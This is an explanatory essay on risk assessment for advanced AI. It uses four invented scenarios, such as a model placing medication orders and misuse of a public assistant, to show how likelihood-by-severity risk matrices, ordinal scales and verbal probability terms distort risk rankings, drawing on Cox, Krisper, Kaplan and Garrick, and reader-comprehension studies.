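# Multi-criteria risk assessment for advanced AI systems

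## What a risk assessment has to represent

Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong with an activity or product, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and whether the risk is tolerable. Multi-criteria risk assessment rates a risk on several properties, such as how many people it affects or how closely a human supervises the system, and combines the ratings into one result by a stated rule. Many organisations instead rate a risk only on likelihood and severity, and use a grid to look up its priority.

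The simple version is harder to apply to advanced AI because the same model can be used in very different settings. A hospital can have it suggest a drug dose to a clinician or let it place the order, and a company can offer it to millions of strangers as a chat assistant. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They observe that most AI-specific standards for this process predate general-purpose models and were written for narrower systems.

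### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", although everyday speech uses them interchangeably. Many product safety standards take their vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies that practitioners call Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, also called "impact" or "consequence". The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

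ISO 31000, a standard for managing organisations, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for AI because it deals with harm to people. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also prefer it in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adding that ISO 31000 fits poorly where the danger extends well beyond the developer.

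Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explain the difference between hazard and risk with a sea crossing. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard between the passenger and the hazard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it.

Touzet and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. Developers' published risk estimates mostly measure capabilities, meaning what a model is able to do. A capability is a source of risk, and a test score for it can feed into a risk estimate, but the score is not itself a risk estimate because it contains neither a likelihood nor a quantity of harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an informal example of an entry that has both. The hazard is a language model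 whose output encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates its severity "critical" and its likelihood "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Comparing that likelihood with another would also require knowing what it is measured over, such as each answer, each user or each year of operation.

Guide 51 further splits the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. If a hospital ward uses an AI prescribing tool, exposure starts when the ward switches the tool on. The hazardous event might be an order for ten times the right dose, and the possibility of avoiding harm depends mostly on whether someone notices the error.

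### Risk as a list of scenarios

A single probability and a single severity are enough for one kind of accident. Real systems can fail in many ways, and Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk allows for that. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

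$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Here $s_i$ describes a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage, which need not be a single number. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example in which the scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the consequences are $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment. The definition does not require converting these consequences into a common unit such as dollars.

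Critics of the large American reactor safety study of the 1970s objected that nobody can list every scenario, and that the dangerous ones are exactly those missing from the list. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point but note that it applies equally to whatever one would build in place of the reactor. They add a line to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that no such scenario has occurred in the years of operation so far. This is some evidence for a type of machine with a long record, but little for a recently released AI system.

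Many textbooks and most practitioners shorten the definition to "risk is probability times consequence". Multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding up the results gives the average, or expected, damage:

$$E = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Kaplan and Garrick find the shorthand misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever probability times damage is the same for both. They prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The expected damage is the mean of this curve, and in their words "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey a risk. The curves for two designs can cross if one is more prone to small accidents and the other to large ones, and then neither is simply riskier. A single curve is also not enough when the frequencies themselves are uncertain, so their full definition uses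 a family of curves, each with a stated degree of confidence.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Few organisations draw such curves. Most use ratings instead, and how a rating can be used depends on its type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains with examples.

- A nominal scale only sorts things into kinds. Apples, oranges and pears are different, and none of them comes first.
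- An ordinal scale also puts things in order. Finishing places in a race tell you who beat whom, but the winner may have been ahead by a second or by an hour.
- On an interval scale the differences have a fixed size as well. Temperature in Celsius is the usual case: from 10 to 20 degrees is the same step as from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not "twice as warm" as 10, which becomes clear in Fahrenheit, where the two readings are 68 and 50.
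- A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Weight works like this, and so does probability.

An AI assessment usually contains several of these types of measurement at once. The sector in which a system works is nominal. Its level of autonomy (how far its actions take effect without a person approving or being able to stop them) is normally ordinal, the date of its last audit is an interval measurement, and the number of people exposed is a ratio measurement. Multiplying a probability by a number of people gives an expected number of people, but multiplying "likelihood 4" by "severity 3" gives a 12 with no fixed meaning, because both scores are ordinal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to treating Stevens's types as rules, arguing that people who apply them ignore decades of work in data analysis. What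 follows needs only the distinction between an order and an amount.

### The matrix, and what further attributes add

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority to each pair of likelihood and severity categories. A small invented one looks like this:

| Chance per year | Minor injury | Serious injury | Many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
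| Below 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

An assessor picks a row and a column in the table and reads the word where they meet. For example, a machine with a 5% chance of seriously injuring someone this year is a medium priority.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places threats as different as floods, cyber attacks and heatwaves on one five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%. They cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only the next two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen gets the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. Common scales let planners compare unlike threats and decide what to work on first. Krisper counts 24 problems with such methods and would abolish risk matrices, but grants that people find them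 simple and use them when they have little or no data.

A multi-attribute method rates more attributes and needs an explicit combination rule. An attribute is any one property of a system or risk that the assessment records, and a combination rule is the formula, table or maximum that turns several ratings into one result. In the procedure Krisper describes, carmakers rate a hazardous situation for severity, exposure and how well the driver could control it. They add the three ranks and translate the total into a safety level, which sets how demanding the development process must be. One AI developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a hazard score between 1 and 64. Even the British grid uses a combination rule within one axis, since its impact score covers seven dimensions, from human welfare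 to international order, and the most severe consequences drive the result.

The rule for combining ratings can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose one risk is rated 5, 1 and 1 on three attributes and another is rated 3, 3 and 3. Averaging ranks the second higher, at 3 against about 2.3, while taking the maximum ranks the first higher, at 5 against 3.

### Four invented risks

Four risks from one imaginary model show what likelihood and severity leave out. Expected harm here means the average number of people seriously harmed per year.

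| Risk | Situation | People | Chance of serious harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model proposes medication orders and a clinician approves them | 50,000 patients a year | 1 in 5,000 per patient | 50,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10 |
| B | The model places the orders itself | 5,000 patients a year | 1 in 500 per patient | 5,000 ÷ 500 = 10 |
| C | The model serves the public as an assistant | 20 million users | 1 in 2 million per user per year | 20 million ÷ 2 million = 10 |
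| D | Someone misuses that assistant to cause a mass disaster | 1 million victims | 1 in 100,000 per year for the whole event | 1 million ÷ 100,000 = 10 |

By expected harm the four are identical, and hardly anyone would treat them identically.

D is the easiest to distinguish from the others. If errors affect patients independently, A harms between 5 and 15 people in about nine years out of ten, and harms nobody in roughly one year out of 22,000. D harms nobody in 99,999 years out of 100,000, and a million people in the remaining one. Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows this difference clearly, but it doesn't distinguish A, B and C, whose curves are practically the same. Those three differ in their scenario descriptions, the $s_i$, and an assessor who wants the result to reflect those differences has to turn them into attributes.

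Individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person suffers serious harm, is an obvious measure to consider. A patient in B faces ten times the risk of a patient in A and 4,000 times that of a user in C. In D, nobody's risk can exceed 1 in 100,000, and it is lower if the victims come from a larger population.

A risk assessment also has to represent the clinician's effect on harm. A and B use the same model, so any test of its capabilities gives the same score for both. If their patients are alike, the tenfold difference in the rate of harm means that clinicians in A stop about nine out of ten harmful orders. An assessor would want to know whether they will still do so after a year of mostly correct suggestions. B looks as small a risk as A only because it has few patients. With 50,000 patients and the same rate of harm, its expected harm would be 100. Independence matters here too,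 because a faulty update could affect a whole ward in one night, and in B nobody approves the orders before they take effect.

It also matters who the ten victims are. Guide 51 has a category for vulnerable consumers, whose age, literacy or physical or mental condition puts them at greater risk. The average in C could hide such a group. If all ten victims come from 20,000 especially fragile users, each of them faces a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm, which is worse than in A. The victims in D may never have used the assistant. "Serious harm" is also a coarse label. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, points to European guidelines that grade injuries partly by whether recovery is possible, which a count of victims doesn't record. A system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work safely, also differs a good deal between a hospital ward and a chat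 window open to anyone.

The probabilities also differ in kind. Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for how often something would happen in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. A hospital can get a fair estimate of the frequency of A by counting victims for a few years. D can't be counted this way, so its 1 in 100,000 is a judgement about what someone might attempt and whether it would succeed. If equally careful experts said 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the expected harm would be 100 or 1, respectively.

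Finally, C and D belong to the same product. An assessor who lists each scenario separately records two risks of ten people a year. An assessor who lists each product records one risk of twenty people a year, and one who assesses the model itself, including the hospital work, records forty.

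## How a likelihood-by-impact matrix distorts rankings

Once an assessor has decided what counts as one risk, rating it on a matrix takes minutes. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model uses these invented scales:

| Rating | Likelihood: chance that it happens this year | Severity: people seriously harmed if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 10 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 99 |
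| 3 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 999 |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | 1,000 to 9,999 |
| 5 | Above 50% | 10,000 or more |

The assessor multiplies the likelihood and severity ratings. A score of up to 5 is green (low priority), 6 to 12 is yellow (medium) and 15 or more is red (high). In A, serious harm to about ten patients a year is almost certain, so it has a likelihood of 5, a severity of 2 and a score of 10. B and C get the same ratings. D has a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5, so it scores 5. A, B and C are yellow and D is green, although the expected harm is ten people a year in every case.

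### What each step discards

The grid hides a large disagreement about D's probability. Careful experts might put it anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, a hundredfold range, but they would all score its likelihood as 1 because every estimate is below 0.1%. The grid can also exaggerate small changes, as it does with A. If a recount lowers A's expected number of victims from ten to nine, its severity falls from 2 to 1, which halves its score and moves it from yellow to green.

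Range compression means giving the same rating to risks of very different size. D's cell is a bad case because both of its categories are open-ended. A 1 in 1,001 annual chance of harming a million people also falls in that cell. Its expected harm is about 999 people a year, a hundred times that of A, but it gets half A's score. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a digest in the oil-industry magazine JPT of work by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives an example in money. On one scale, every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6, so a loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP, would also score 6.

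Multiplying the ratings discards more information. The 25 cells of the invented grid contain only 14 different products, which are then reduced to three colours. D scores 5, but so does a risk that will almost certainly harm a handful of people.

Some organisations print a number in each coloured cell to recover some of the detail. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, examines a US Army grid that gives 3.8 to the red cell for "almost certain" and "serious", and 4.0 to the red cell for "highly likely" and "catastrophic". The numbers fit a weighted sum, 0.4 times likelihood plus 0.6 times severity (Wall calls it a product), and Wall found no justification for the weights. More broadly, Wall argues that how risky something is depends on how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, as well as on likelihood and consequence. The colours reflect the preferences of whoever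 chose them, which may not match the decision-maker's.

Krisper's catalogue of 24 problems follows the same path from estimate to decision:

| Phase | Problems in Krisper's catalogue |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to rate | Missing factors, correlated factors, irrelevant factors, nonlinear effects |
| Rating it | Ordinal scales, arbitrary scale design, range compression, ambiguous wording, neglected uncertainty, errors at category borders, human bias, human inconsistency |
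| Combining the ratings | Undefined arithmetic, arbitrary formulas, one rating dominating the others, neglected correlations |
| Ranking the results | Arbitrary thresholds, inconsistency, scores that don't change in step with the risk, ties, reversed order, unknown confidence |
| Deciding | A false impression of benefit, feedback that arrives years late |

The total somewhat overstates the case against matrices, because some of the problems also affect fully quantitative methods. Krisper grants this for the four problems of the first phase and for the late feedback. It is surely true of human bias too, since people have to supply the probabilities.

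### Multiplied ranks in the wrong order

Besides creating ties and losing detail, a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats an example from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds. Under a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882C, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. But a one-ounce spill is "negligible" and a ten-pound spill is at least "marginal", so the machine that loses 52.5 pounds a week is rated medium risk and the one that loses 10 pounds is rated high. This happens because the top frequency category has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week get the same frequency rating as one.

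Krisper adds an example in which multiplying impact by frequency ranks the smaller leak higher. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's scales, the car has an impact of 2 and a frequency of 3, for a score of 6, while the plane has an impact of 4 and a frequency of 1, for a score of 4. Yet the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26 (Krisper's text gives about 100 for the car, which understates the gap). The ranking also depends on rounding, because "every six months" lies between the categories "monthly" and "yearly". An assessor who rounds it to "monthly" gives the plane a score of 8 instead of 4, which puts it above the car.

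Reversing the direction of the scales can also change the ranking, even if every estimate and category stays the same. D, with ratings of 1 and 5, scores 5 and ranks below a risk with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, which scores 6. If both scales are reversed, so that 1 is the worst rating and the lowest product is the most urgent, D scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the other risk scores 4 × 3 = 12, so D ranks first. Thomas and colleagues found both conventions in the 30 oil and gas papers they reviewed. Five used 1 for the worst rating, and the rest used the highest number.

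These distortions could not happen if the assessor multiplied actual probabilities by actual numbers of victims instead of multiplying ordinal ratings. Wolters Kluwer points out that the scores in guidance from Britain's civil aviation regulator imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, but nobody measured that factor of two.

### Moving the boundaries, or the hazard

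No rule fixes where one category ends and the next begins, so Thomas and colleagues tested how much the choice of boundaries affects rankings. They kept the first category on each axis unchanged, stretched or shrank the others by a common multiplier, and ranked the same risks again. Under most of the scoring conventions they tried, the ranking depended on the multiplier, and a small change in the category ranges could greatly change the priorities.

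An assessor can get the same effect by leaving the boundaries alone and dividing the hazard. Suppose the hospital in A lists its ten wards separately. The expected number of seriously harmed patients is then one per ward per year, and each ward has a 63% chance of at least one, so its likelihood is still 5. Its severity is now 1, so its score is 5. One yellow risk has become ten green ones, although no patient is safer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* calls this "accident splitting" and warns that a matrix gives no help with the overall risk because its users consider one issue at a time. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, quote an ISO standard that acknowledges that no number of low risks counts as a medium one.

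The splitting can be unintentional. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code asks providers of advanced AI models to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. A provider could list "misuse for mass harm" as one risk or as twenty separate kinds. In a matrix, the longer list would make the risk look milder.

A matrix can also distort rankings within a single hazard when its severity is uncertain. Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's weather bureau, compare two rain forecasts in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. In the first, moderate, severe and extreme rain each have a probability of 9%. In the second, moderate rain has a probability of 11% and anything worse is impossible. If each column of the matrix counts only the probability of its own severity level, and the lowest likelihood category ends at 10%,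 the first forecast produces no warning and the second produces a yellow one, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27% in the first and 11% in the second.

They fix this by making the columns overlap, with the labels "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster marks one cell in each column and issues the highest of the resulting warnings. This amounts to reading a few points off Kaplan and Garrick's curve, and it guarantees that the warning never falls when the hazard becomes more likely or more severe. It would help with a risk like C, where the harm to one user might be anything from a bad week to a death, but not with the ten wards, because they are separate entries.

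### The colouring that Cox allows

Cox set three conditions that a matrix's cell colours must meet to agree with likelihood times severity. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post on Eight to Late, explains them step by step. Both axes run from 0 to 1, and red marks the highest priority and green the lowest.

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
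- Betweenness: a line that climbs from a green cell to a red one passes through a cell of some other colour on the way, so a small increase in likelihood and severity can't take a risk straight from bottom to top.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully manage this, because the curves along which likelihood times severity is constant slope downwards, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore asks it only of the red and green cells.

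These conditions rule out nearly all ways of coloring the matrix. For example, red and green cells can never share an edge. If they did, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would slope, leaving part of the green cell above the curve and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones, which weak consistency forbids.

Next, take the bottom row, where the likelihood goes down to zero. However bad the outcome, a cell in that row contains risks as small as one likes, including some smaller than risks in the green corner cell. It can't be red, and neither can any cell in the left-hand column. With betweenness and consistent colouring added, Cox proves that the whole bottom row and the whole left-hand column must be green. The second row and second column then can't contain red, because their cells touch green ones. On a four-by-four grid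 with three colours this leaves exactly one possibility:

| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

A three-by-three grid has only one colouring that passes the consistency test, with a single red cell in the top right corner. Krisper reports that a five-by-five grid has two such colourings. The small matrix in the previous section fails the test because it has "High" in its middle row and middle column. Thomas and colleagues also found inconsistent colours in most of the papers they examined.

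Even the permitted colouring can misrank hazards in neighbouring colours. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.24 and a severity of 0.95 is green although its risk is 0.23, while one with a likelihood and severity of 0.26 each is yellow although its risk is only 0.07. Only comparisons between red and green are reliable. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The exact share depends on the grid and on how the hazards are spread. If they are spread evenly over the table above, where 7 of the 16 cells are green and 4 are red, the probability that a pair has one of each is 2 × 7/16 × 4/16, or about 22%. The same calculation gives 12% for the three-by-three grid. Many of the remaining pairs are also ranked correctly, but it is impossible to tell which ones from the colours.

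Cox's conditions make a matrix consistent partly by coloring the bottom row green, which gives the lowest priority to every disaster in the lowest likelihood category, however many people it would kill. This is awkward for AI because D belongs in the bottom row of any such grid.

### Worse than a coin

Cox's harshest result concerns hazards that are rarer the more severe they are. Take a two-by-two grid with both axes cut at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both its likelihood and severity are above the cut, "low" if both are below it, and "medium" otherwise. Let $p$ be the likelihood, and suppose that all the risks lie on the line

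$$\text{severity} = 0.75 - p, \qquad 0 \le p \le 0.75.$$

Every medium risk on the line is smaller than every low one. The size of each risk is $p(0.75 - p)$, which is zero at both ends of the line and peaks at about 0.141 when $p = 0.375$. When $p$ is below 0.25, severity is above 0.5, so the risk is rated medium, but its size is less than 0.125. When $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, likelihood and severity are both below 0.5, so the risk is rated low, but its size is between 0.125 and 0.141. When $p$ is above 0.5, the risk is rated medium again and its size is again below 0.125.

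If the likelihoods are spread evenly along the line, a third of the risks are rated low and two thirds are rated medium. Two risks picked at random get different ratings in four cases out of nine, and whenever they do, the matrix puts them in the wrong order. Someone who follows the matrix and tosses a coin for ties is therefore right 28% of the time, compared with half the time for someone who always tosses a coin. The average risk rated low is also nearly twice the size of the average risk rated medium, so the errors aren't trivial.

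Hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid, as defenders rightly object. The four-by-four colouring above ranks the same risks correctly, with those near the ends of the line in green and the larger ones in the middle in yellow. But it would misrank a set that included both the 0.23 and the 0.07 risks above. As with the risks on the line, the more likely of those two is the less severe.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the effect in real data on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The frequencies came mostly from Canadian donors between 1987 and 1996, and the infections were rated on British health service scales. Severity and frequency had a rank correlation of −0.81, so Cox's condition held. The matrix compressed the range of risks, with the green category covering values from 0.003 to 3, a factor of a thousand. But the colours were in the right order, as Epstein–Barr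 virus was yellow and its risk of 90 was larger than any in green.

The researchers found a reversal only after adding four hypothetical infections, which they generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated yellow, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated green. Because the reversal depends on invented infections, it is weak evidence that matrices mislead blood services. The study is also weak evidence that matrices are safe, since there were only twelve cases and the researchers chose the severity numbers themselves, as powers of ten.

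Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and impact to be negatively correlated in many, perhaps most, of the settings where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the worst accidents rare. The four AI risks have the same pattern. A, B and C are near-certain with moderate impact, and D is improbable with enormous impact.

### Logarithmic axes

Much of this damage comes from scales that are uneven or too short, and a designer can repair that. On a logarithmic scale each category covers a range ten times as high as the one before. Let a frequency rating of 6 mean about once a year, 5 about once in ten years, and so on down to 1 for once in 100,000 years. Let a severity rating of 1 mean about ten victims, 2 about a hundred, and so on up to 6 for a million. Then add the ratings instead of multiplying them:

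- A, B and C: 6 + 1 = 7
- D: 1 + 6 = 7

All four now lie on one diagonal line of equal risk. Addition works here because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total measures expected harm in powers of ten. International shipping guidelines, which the Ministry of Defence reproduces, use an index of this sort. Multiplying the ratings instead can give different scores to risks with the same expected harm. For example, an accident that happens once in a hundred years and harms a thousand people also has an expected harm of ten people a year. Its ratings of 4 and 3 add up to 7, like the others, but multiply to 12, compared with 6 for A and D.

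A logarithmic scale also removes the open-ended top category, provided that the scale is long enough to include the worst case. Since no category reaches down to zero, Cox's argument for a green bottom row no longer applies. Readers who understand the scale can also combine the risks of the ten wards. With a severity of 0 for a single victim, each ward has an index of 6, and ten 6s make a 7. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) finds that logarithmic axes better separate hazards whose sizes differ enormously, though it demonstrates this with a hypothetical example.

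Each cell still spans a factor of ten in both likelihood and impact, so, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes, risk varies a hundredfold within it. A risk with an index of 7 can therefore be almost ten times as large as one with an index of 8, and the order is certain only when two indices differ by at least 2. Narrower categories would help if the estimates were precise enough. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* notes that more levels give better resolution but, when data are thin, lower confidence in the final estimate. For D, where careful experts can differ by a factor of a hundred, a finer likelihood scale would mostly record noise.

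The repaired grid gives A, B, C and D the same index because it reproduces expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick had already objected to using expected harm to rank a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance, and a decision-maker may reasonably want to rank D higher. Wall's point about preferences applies here, and it also limits what Cox's theorem can prove, since the theorem assumes that likelihood times severity is the correct answer. But this doesn't justify the original five-by-five grid, which put D below the others because of where its categories happened to end, not because anyone had decided to care less about catastrophes.

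### Screening and discussion

Many practitioners would say that all this expects too much of a simple tool. Talbot, a security risk specialist who helped build commercial software for making risk matrices, argues in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017) that a matrix is for sorting risks into rough priorities and getting people to talk. In this view, any risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Talbot also claims that no tool can reliably compare random pairs of hazards, but this goes too far, because anyone with sound estimates of probability and harm can compare any two hazards by expected harm. The quality of the estimates limits the comparison, and a matrix adds its own errors to those in the estimates.

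In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) concedes that multiplying likelihood by consequence sets a matrix up to fail, but calls this easy to fix. Talbot's example matrix adds the ratings instead. Adding and multiplying can rank risks differently, although Talbot says they would prioritise them in the same way. Adding puts D ahead of the risk rated 2 and 3, by 6 to 5, while multiplying puts it behind, by 5 to 6. Talbot also argues that critics pick badly designed grids and vaguely worded risks, and then judge the matrix as if nobody used anything else. In practice, Talbot writes, an assessor plots a point only after writing down the source of the risk, the event, what it threatens and the consequences, and drawing on threat assessments and historical data. By Talbot's account, funding for countermeasures then depends on a later evaluation, not on the colour in the matrix.

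This is a fair description of good practice, but other tools then provide most of the analysis, which weakens the case for the matrix. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, though Talbot fairly objects that hardly anyone has studied benefits such as better discussion. Talbot also notes that matrices are popular among successful organisations, but this is weak evidence because unsuccessful ones use them too.

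The screening defence works best for small, familiar hazards. A leaking pipe in an office kitchen, for example, can be fixed without estimating a probability distribution. The defence is weakest for D, because a screen is meant to avoid dropping anything important, and the five-by-five grid would drop D as green even if its expected harm were a hundred times greater. A longer logarithmic scale reduces that danger. So does a rule that anything in the top severity category gets a detailed analysis whatever its likelihood, which is close to what the Ministry of Defence recommends. The Ministry uses the matrix for an early, coarse sift and forbids relying on it alone for complex or high-consequence issues. Vatanpour and colleagues take much the same position and would use the matrix only as one input to a decision.

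The Ministry also suggests drawing an uncertain risk with error bars instead of as a single point. On the logarithmic grid, D would then be a bar across three likelihood categories, with an index from 6 to 8, and A would be a much shorter bar.

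## How people fill in and read the ratings

A better grid doesn't help if the people who use it misunderstand it. The assessor has to turn an estimate into a category, the reader has to turn the category back into an estimate, and either can make a mistake even if the other doesn't. On the invented five-point scale, an assessor can correctly give D a likelihood of 1 and A a likelihood of 5, and a manager can still conclude that A is five times as likely as D, when it is actually about 100,000 times as likely.

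### Choosing a category

Many rating forms offer words such as "unlikely" and define them numerically in a separate guide or not at all. Psychologists have mostly studied such words by asking readers what an author meant by them. An assessor has the same problem as those readers, because choosing a word on the form means guessing what its designer meant.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers sentences from a report by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. The IPCC's guidelines define "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Participants who saw the sentences without numbers gave a median estimate of 33% for both terms. A quarter of the participants took "very likely", which the guidelines define as above 90%, to mean less than 70%.

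Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives (it is unlikely that cyclones will not become more intense), which may have confused some people, although answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term. A later experiment, reported in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), gave less alarming averages. Its 924 participants read sentences from American intelligence reports and put "unlikely" at 29% on average, but individuals still differed a lot. When the sentence contained words alone, the range that a participant gave for a term overlapped with the official range by only 32% on average. Adding the numbers in brackets after the term raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, partly because about half of the people who had the link never clicked on it. "Unlikely" had the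 worst overlap of the four terms tested, which is unfortunate for AI, where many disputes are about unlikely events.

People also tend to read these words as less extreme than the author intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, the public's readings were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This matters most for something like D. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, and D's yearly probability is a thousandth of that, so the assessor has to write a number.

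Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Such a low number can make sense, since a skier might well call a 10% chance of an avalanche high. Official scales also define the word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO, while the American intelligence standard that Wintle and colleagues tested uses 55–80%.

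Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses such words fairly consistently, though other studies dispute this. If people are consistent, one assessor's ratings of A, B, C and D can be compared with each other, but the ratings may not be comparable if the hospital team rates A and B and a security team rates C and D.

Two further problems remain even if everyone agrees on what the words mean. Wintle and colleagues note that people interpret an ambiguous probability differently depending on how severe the outcome is. Severity could then affect the likelihood rating as well as the severity rating, so the assessment would partly count it twice. The description of the event may also be vague. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers who disagree about a "very unlikely" abrupt change in ocean circulation may be disagreeing about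 what counts as abrupt. Similarly, one expert may take "misuse causes a mass disaster" to mean a thousand victims and another a million, and a numerical likelihood scale would not reveal the misunderstanding.

### Reading the grid

Until recently there were almost no experiments on whether people understand a finished matrix. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. They described two hypothetical flood risks using the likelihood bands of the UK's national register, whose boundaries (0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%) are each five times the one before. A move of one cell can therefore represent very different changes in probability. Reductions from 10% to 2% and from 0.5% to 0.1% are both one step on the grid, but the first removes eight percentage points and the second removes 0.4.

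In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices: a standard one with rectangular cells, one with square cells, or a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew larger towards the high end. They could nearly all read off simple facts, such as which risk was more likely. With the standard matrix they got 6.80 of 8 such questions right. They did much worse on 18 questions that required them to compare the sizes of risks or of reductions:

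| Format | Mean comparison score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Text | 7.21 |
| Square cells | 7.20 |
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Logarithmic cells | 7.75 |

Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small. This is a weak result for a format whose main attraction is that people can compare risks at a glance. But each display contained at most two risks, and a grid may well have a bigger advantage over text when there are eighty risks to compare.

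The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the labels on the scales. Half saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. The mean comparison score was 7.61 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which is easier to read off the second set, but the improvement remained large when those questions were excluded. The second set also helped people who saw only text, so the benefit came from the numbers, not the grid. People who saw the second set still got more than two in five comparisons wrong.

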